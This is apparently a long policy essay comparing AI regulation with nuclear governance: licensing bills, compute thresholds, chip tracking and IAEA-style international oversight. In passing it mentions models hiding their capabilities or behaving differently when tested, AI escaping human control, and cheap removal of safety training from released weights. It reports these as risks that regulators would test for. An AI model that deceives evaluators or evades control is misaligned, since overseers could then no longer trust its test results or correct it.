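The framework's licensing requirement covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It is much weaker than a reactor licence. A developer would have to maintain a testing programme, but the framework sets no passing standard and doesn't require an estimate of the chance of an accident. Its "safety brakes" are notices to consumers and a right to have a person review a decision, which have little to do with stopping a machine.

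These gaps were understandable in a one-page outline, but most of the difficulty lay in filling them. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, pointed out that the government would have to define key elements before it could license AI firms. The detailed bill had not appeared by the end of the year.

### From reactors to aeroplanes

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee questioned Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith strongly supported the framework, including the licence, but used other analogies. According to the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*, he told Blumenthal, "You can't drive a car until you get a license." He wanted AI that controls something like an electrical grid to have a safety brake, which he compared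 to a household circuit breaker.

Smith gave the most detail when Jon Ossoff asked who would need the licence, and whether it would cover training a model, selling access to it or using it in another product. Smith said it would mostly cover a model's first release, and compared the developer to Boeing, which cannot sell a new plane to United Airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it. He said a future "GPT-12" might need similar certification, and developers might have to tell an authority when a large training run begins and ends.

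Aircraft are a better analogy for AI than reactors in one respect, because a manufacturer makes many copies of one design for customers to use elsewhere. But certifying an aircraft design is closer to pre-market approval than to licensing. It also depends on the same kind of knowledge as a reactor review. Engineers know what loads a wing will meet and can bend one until it breaks, but switching to the aircraft analogy did not give Smith a test like that for GPT-12.

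Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover whichever models were most powerful at the time or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith called this one of the critical questions. Regulating a handful of expensive models would be fairly easy, he said, but an academic might later build a cheap model that did only four things well, including helping to create a virus. He didn't want a licence so demanding that only a few big companies could get it, or one that people needed for harmless work.

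Dally thought the answer depended on the application, since a model that chooses a medical procedure is riskier than one that controls a building's temperature. In his opening statement, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he said that anyone could send AI software across the world "at the press of a button" and that no country or company controlled a choke point. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this view, but Dally was right that software is easy to send abroad.

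Hartzog worried that the rules would be too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" and said companies turn them into box-checking exercises without changing their business models. He preferred duties of loyalty and care, liability for defective design, and outright bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition. He also thought lawmakers should ask whether certain systems should exist before deciding how to supervise them. A licensing agency can address that question only if it is willing to refuse licences.

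John Kennedy doubted that the Senate was ready to write a comprehensive bill and expected it to take "baby steps".

### A narrower licence in 2024

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a more limited framework in April 2024. It covered only the risk that AI might help someone mount a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Developers of the largest models would have to notify the government before training them, protect them from theft and obtain a licence before release. The type of licence would determine how widely they could share the model. The senators did not decide who would run the scheme, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body or a new agency.

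This is still a licensing proposal, but it draws less on the reactor analogy. The senators limited the review to four dangers, so an agency would not have to certify that a model was safe in general. A follow-up bill later that year, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have assigned the review to the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

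### Testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. By then, Altman had turned against requiring government approval before release. The bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days, but it would not create a licence or a new agency. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

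The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. The bill would require developers to let the department test their models for loss of control, use as a weapon, deception and other dangers, and the department would then give each developer a report on the risks. The government would have no power to block a release, so a company that cooperated fully could still release its model after receiving an alarming report.

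The bill's sponsors may have wanted evidence before settling on a permanent system of oversight. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend such a system to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed it there in June 2026.

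Hawley and Blumenthal would depart from the reactor precedent by giving the testing to the Energy Department. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Regulation went to the new NRC, and promotion went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. A practical reason for choosing the department is that it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and can carry out classified tests.

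That expertise is even more relevant to the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 27 July 2026. It would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to create a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the national laboratories would test whether models produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively.

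KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reported that the duties would fall on developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or had trained a model with an enormous amount of computing. They would test for "AI nuclear incidents", which include giving someone help likely to lead to an illegal nuclear weapon, revealing restricted data and losing control of nuclear material. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating such risks, and the bill would formally establish a team. Her aide Andrew Caprio told the same reporter that the programme was research and "not putting guardrails on it".

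Nuclear technology is no longer an analogy for AI in this bill. People can want weapons scientists to check whether a model can explain how to make a bomb without believing that the model resembles a reactor. The bill keeps only the earlier proposals' idea that outsiders should examine a model before its public release. Its name and subject suggest a reactor-style regulator more strongly than its provisions do.

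Narrowing the subject also makes measurement easier. Weapons scientists know which design details are correct and which are secret, so they can check a model's answers against what they know. No comparable reference exists for judging whether a model will remain under human control.

ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill was in the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracker entry, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, lists no action other than the bill's introduction.

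Another bill from the same month would give the government a power closer to the NRC's power to close a plant. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

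### Where a model differs from a reactor

A power reactor has one main purpose, which keeps the list of possible accidents manageable, whereas a general-purpose model might do anything from drafting a contract to giving advice on chemistry. The 2025 bill's definition of "adverse AI incidents" is correspondingly broad, ranging from a system that escapes human control to a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. An engineer could not trace all of these through a set of safety systems and add up the probabilities.

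A reactor also stays where its owner built it, so a regulator can order the owner to shut it down. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. According to Hendrix's transcript, Bengio told senators in July 2023 that a company might spend $100 million training a model, after which others could adapt the published version very cheaply. Bengio also quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Hinton's comparison is with a weapon, and it is a stronger argument for controlling the publication of powerful models than for licensing their operation.

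Although models can be copied, a licensing agency could still review a model before its first release, while only one company holds it. The 2025 bill counts open-source publication as deployment for this reason. But the agency would have to get the decision right the first time. For models already in circulation, Russell suggests that computer chips might be designed to run only software that comes with proof that it is safe. He concedes that this would be a huge task. If it worked, it would replace part of a licensing agency's work.

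Accident probability is the hardest part of the analogy to apply to AI. Reactor engineers calculate a one-in-a-million risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, instead of running a million reactors to measure it. No one can yet break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates, so developers have to rely mostly on testing the whole model.

Testing can establish a low failure rate if the trials are numerous and realistic. If a tester runs *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three million clean trials would support a claimed failure rate below one in a million. A developer can run that many trials far more cheaply than a reactor company could, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble future use. People who want to misuse a model will search for cases the tester missed. A model might also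 behave differently when it detects a test, and the 2025 bill's definition of "scheming" includes hiding true capabilities.

Even experts' estimates are of little use in judging the risk. Bengio told senators that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but how much risk would remain depends on the original likelihood, which is unknown.

Russell replies that this ignorance should count against the developer. If a company cannot show that its system's risk is below a set level, it should not deploy the system, just as it could not operate a reactor by arguing that nobody knew how to analyse the design. This position is consistent, and it is the strictest use of the analogy. Applied to catastrophic risk today, it would probably keep every frontier model off the market. Lawmakers who want such models to remain available need a weaker standard, such as tests for particular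 dangers or Russell's list of forbidden behaviours. They should not expect a licence based on that standard to give the kind of assurance that a reactor licence gives.

### Capture and delay

Blumenthal warned of regulatory capture at the July hearing, saying that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate". His remedy was to let harmed people sue. The framework included this right, along with strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff and a possible role for state attorneys general. None of these protections appears in the 2025 bill.

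The source cases support his concern. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off shutting down for a safety inspection. When the plant shut down a few weeks later, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Smith's aviation example has a similar weakness. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

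An AI agency would be at a greater disadvantage. Russell told the subcommittee that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence, and that no government agency could match those resources. He argued that recalls could partly make up for this. A company that had to withdraw its product until it could prove the fault would never recur might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to understand its systems. The agency would only have to detect the violation, which is much easier than predicting it. However, people who have downloaded a model can ignore a recall. Blumenthal liked recalls but remembered from his time as attorney general that many consumers ignored them.

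The other common objection is delay. The company behind the Vogtle reactors in Georgia applied for its combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a model would be obsolete by the end of a four-year review. Smith himself said the scheme must not let "the Government slow everything down".

The reactor record is weaker evidence against licensing AI developers than it first appears. Construction of Vogtle's first new reactor took much longer than licensing, and the reactor did not begin commercial operation until 2023. An AI agency could also limit its reviews to a few models and reuse tests from one version to the next. But an agency can review models quickly only if it already has reliable tests, and reactor regulators had decades to develop theirs. Amodei told the subcommittee in 2023 that he would aim to have restraints in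 place by 2025 or 2026. He didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

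## Nuclear material and limits based on computing power

Governments regulate nuclear material as well as nuclear plants. The general principles of an atomic bomb have been public for decades, but nobody can build one without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Some researchers think specialised chips play a similar role in AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Anyone who has the finished model can copy it, because it is just a file. A government that can't control the model might still be able to control the chips, or at least track how developers use them.

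Apart from export controls on chips, lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which are levels of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. One H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would need more than 10,000 years to perform that many.

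### Chips as uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that computing hardware is the easiest input to govern, because data, algorithms and trained models are so easy to share. Large training runs are hard to hide, since they need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count chips and operations. The paper estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a government could monitor those and leave phones and laptops alone.

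An appendix compares the production chains for nuclear material and AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore and process it into yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or, with more enrichment, weapons material. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may end up above or below some level of capability. The paper suggests that regulators could borrow from nuclear accounting by giving chips serial numbers, recording where they go and inspecting data centres. Chips may be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59.

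The paper acknowledges that the comparison between chips and nuclear material has limits. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. Chips also aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can nuclear material. The most serious difference is that nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without training it, whereas someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs the uranium.

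*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which treat the chip supply chain much as governments treat fissile material. Critics object that AI has far more uses than a weapon and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but a legislature needs to know this before it copies the policy.

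### Thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the first prominent threshold. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. No known model had reached 10^26. Sastry and colleagues put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 and wrote that renting enough chips for a 10^26 run would cost at least $100 million, although their assumptions about prices imply about $500 million.

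The order mentions nuclear weapons only as one of the things a model might help someone build, and does not compare computation to uranium. Its drafters may have known the analogy, which was already in use, but convenience is enough to explain why they based the threshold on computing power. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists. In May 2023, Altman had called compute the easiest measure for the same kind of rule, while warning that the threshold might have to change.

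The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act treats the count as an approximation of the model's capabilities. Hatz links the act to product safety law and contrasts it with proposals that borrow from nuclear governance, so the analogy to uranium probably had little influence on this threshold either.

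California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for critical harms and be able to shut the model down. The first version, from February 2024, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That provision would have kept equally capable models covered as training became more efficient, but developers could not easily tell whether it applied to them, and later amendments removed it.

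Committees in both chambers heard the bill that spring and summer. Opponents, including technology trade associations, argued that the state should regulate harmful uses instead of models, much as Montgomery had told the US Senate. They also said that developers of open models couldn't be responsible for what strangers did with them. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. The legislature passed the bill anyway in August. Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, described it as an attempt to prevent AI-induced "catastrophes".

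Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, largely because of the threshold. He warned in his veto message that a law covering only the biggest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom did not mention uranium, but this is a good argument against the analogy, because a small amount of computation can be dangerous in a way that a small amount of uranium can't. It is an odd reason for a veto, though, because it supports a broader law.

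A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener with the same threshold. It requires any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

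*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces SB 53's approach to an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. The experts drew lessons from industries such as tobacco and oil, where companies had withheld evidence of harm. That history supports disclosure, which is most of what SB 53 requires, but it gives no reason to base a legal threshold on the number of computing operations.

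New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a $100 million spending test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including SB 53's $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). American lawmakers seem to have repeated the 10^26 figure more because they copied one another than because they agreed on how much computation is dangerous.

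### Why the number goes out of date

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 reaches critical mass at about 50 kilograms. Designers can use less by surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons, but only up to a point. Enrichment also takes a minimum amount of work, which engineers measure in separative work units. Producing enough material for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 of these units, and better centrifuges only get through them faster. In AI, better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability.

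Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year. Recent estimates for general-purpose models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They modelled capability as

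C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of adding more of it, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used the same methods at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

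The table applies that rate to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish the training in 90 days if they run at 30% of their maximum speed.

| Time from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 43,000 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7,200 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 200 |

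The capability would also fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Even in the first row, a developer would need only roughly 0.2% of the world's supply of AI chips for three months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put that supply at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Chips are in high demand, but many organizations already have enough for a large training run.

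The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year, which would reduce 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, so the decline may slow as the requirement shrinks. These uncertainties affect how soon a threshold becomes outdated more than whether it does.

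A spending test goes out of date even faster, because chips also improve. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations every year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A threshold meant to catch only the largest runs would therefore have to rise every year, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous capability would have to fall. If lawmakers leave the threshold at 10^26, it will serve neither purpose. Much of the disagreement about where to set it arises because people want it to do different things.

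### Models below the line

By late 2026 this was a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company later clarified that its count included reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A commenter there guessed that the largest Claude models still exceeded 10^26 operations.

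In a note published by Willison (2025) in March, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, but OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Suppose a company with billions in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

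| Law | Test | Duties the company escapes for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Reporting the training run and safety test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | All, including the safety plan, testing and shutdown |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The release report, incident reports and risk plan |
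| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as under SB 53 |

If the company has also trained a larger model, SB 53 still requires a risk plan for that model. If it has kept every model below the threshold, it has no obligations under these parts of the law, regardless of its revenue. The revenue test only sorts developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. The ATOMIC Act would instead cover a developer based on either its training compute or $2 billion of investment.

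A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which began circulating in October 2026, set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his further complaint that 10^25 is about 100 times below leading models. Kaplan's figures, published four days after he made that complaint, weaken it considerably, since some frontier models evidently use far less than 10^27. Sacks's worry about start-ups is harder to dismiss, because the same efficiency gains would let small firms do more with 10^25 operations too. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, but after a different complaint, from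 safety advocates who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Distillation and released weights

A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a more capable one. Andrew Caprio, the aide to Representative Maloy, told the Deseret News, in an article that KSL republished, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had asked American models "millions and millions of questions" and recorded the answers. A simple compute threshold doesn't count the operations that went into the original model, even though the new one benefits from them. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Ho and colleagues excluded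 distilled models from their calculation, so the sixfold gain doesn't include savings from distillation.

Released weights are a bigger problem because a person who downloads a model needs far less computing power to run it than the developer needed to train it. Changing the model can also be cheap, as Bengio had warned senators. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single chip. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for small changes like this, which is one reason supporters of open models opposed it.

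Controls on training may therefore only delay the spread of AI capabilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does, and want governments to use the delay to prepare defences. This aim is more modest and more realistic than keeping uranium away from bomb-makers.

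### Filters, moving limits and tests

Supporters of compute thresholds often defend them as a first filter. The regulator can exclude almost every company without examining any models, and a model above the threshold only gets a closer look. This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the closer look can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which don't get a closer look.

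Another reply is that regulators can change the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year. The EU's version is the most flexible, because the European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

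Even annual changes to the threshold may be too slow. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that is right on the day of a review will be six times too high a year later. Cutting it to a sixth at each review would solve that problem, but the threshold would soon cover universities and start-ups, most of whose models are harmless.

Altman preferred testing what a model can do, which would avoid the arithmetic of computing limits. But a regulator would still have to decide which models to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

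OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Loss is a result of training, so a limit based on it would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient. Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data but notes that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

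In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing by purpose and publish the totals, rather than have its training runs judged one at a time. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of computing it uses to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. They admit that companies could cheat the basic version and estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Their scheme resembles nuclear accounting more closely than any of these laws do, because nuclear inspectors track a country's whole declared stock of material rather than waiting for one large batch.

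## The atomic energy agency, treaties and bans

The inspectors who track that material work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Since 2023, technology executives, scientists and UN officials have suggested that AI needs a similar agency. Some described a far more powerful body than the IAEA, which mainly checks governments' records.

### What the agency does

Under the usual agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and reports how much enters, leaves and remains at each site. Inspectors audit the records, measure samples, and put seals and cameras on the stores. The agency calls these checks safeguards. They rely on a simple sum:

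material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 350 kg should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find only 440 kg, someone has to explain the missing 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This check is less reliable at large plants. At one that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also depend on the seals and cameras.

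If a country appears to be cheating, the agency's head reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

National regulators such as the NRC license reactors; the IAEA does not, and it can't forbid research. A country may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if it declares the work and lets inspectors in. For decades the agency mostly checked what governments had chosen to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were making routine visits. The agency has since asked countries for wider access, but they can refuse.

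### Twenty-five years of negotiation

The first US proposal, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was much more ambitious. It called for an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. No country could veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

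Researchers who look to this history for lessons about AI mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Their explanations for its failure, summarised by Hatz, include Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One group of researchers concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Governments then settled for less. President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957 to promote that technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got a right to civilian technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate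 disarmament. Those five kept their weapons and do not have to accept the same inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The researchers who blame the Baruch Plan's failure on fear of American dominance think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. By then both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

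### An IAEA for AI

Six days after Altman mentioned the IAEA to senators, OpenAI published a fuller version of the idea. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argues that the world will probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. An international authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed them. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

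Only the inspections and audits really resemble the IAEA's work. An agency that decides whether a company may release its product is more like a worldwide NRC, and no country has given an international body that power over its nuclear industry. OpenAI also suggests that major projects could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. That would be a true arms control limit if they could agree on how to measure capability growth. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen to a country that refused to take part.

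In July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The heads of two rival companies preferred American institutions as models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body like the one that oversees US stockbrokers.

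Altman's leverage has a nuclear precedent, since the United States has long required safeguards from countries that buy its reactors and fuel. However, an American-led forum could easily face the same objection that sank the Baruch Plan. That September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models instead, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A country that can download a good model has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access to an American one.

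### Bengio's treaty and the shared laboratory

Yoshua Bengio gave Congress a broader plan on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he explains that he and other leading researchers had shortened their estimates of how long AI would take to match people at a broad range of tasks. He told the senators it might take only a few years, and that even five years would leave too little time to prepare.

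In his opening statement, which Hendrix transcribed, Bengio named four things that governments could try to control:

- who has access to powerful systems
- whether the systems act as their makers intend
- how capable they are, which depends on algorithms, computing power and data
- what they can do in the world, directly or through people

A treaty could limit access and computing power, and perhaps whether some systems can connect to the internet. A requirement that systems act as intended would be much harder to write into a treaty, because no inspector can yet measure whether they will.

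Bengio wanted national licences as well as international rules. He argued in comments to a federal advisory committee that countries should agree to international monitoring because computer viruses and biological viruses cross borders easily. Poorer countries would have a reason to sign if they shared in the benefits of AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, with civilian nuclear technology as the benefit.

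He also expected regulation to fail sometimes, so he wanted research on defences against AI systems that escape human control. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his request for "several highly secure and decentralized labs operating under multilateral oversight". These nonprofit labs would bring AI researchers together with specialists in national security and in biological and chemical weapons.

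Bengio's proposal resembles the CERN for AI safety that Gary Marcus had proposed in May, because several governments would share the cost and the oversight. But CERN would be a poor template for Bengio's laboratories. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 under a convention that rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, whereas laboratories that studied how to fight a rogue AI would have to keep some of their findings secret.

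CERN also places no limits on anyone. A member country can build its own particle accelerator, but few want to, because a large one costs billions and earns no revenue. AI companies already had investors and customers in 2023, so they would have had little reason to stop if a public laboratory had opened. OpenAI's post mentions a joint government project that would absorb many existing efforts. Such a project would restrain competition, but it is much closer to the authority Baruch proposed than to CERN.

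### Speeches and parliamentary evidence

Speakers at the United Nations have mostly used nuclear history as encouragement. At the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the IAEA as one possible model. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the body would gather expertise and support research. Neither task involves inspection. Guterres also acknowledged that powerful models were already widely available, that AI tools could spread across the world with little trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

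Mozambique's deputy foreign minister went further and asked for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the use of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that monitoring would be difficult in practice because there were no agreed standards for testing AI systems for misuse or safety.

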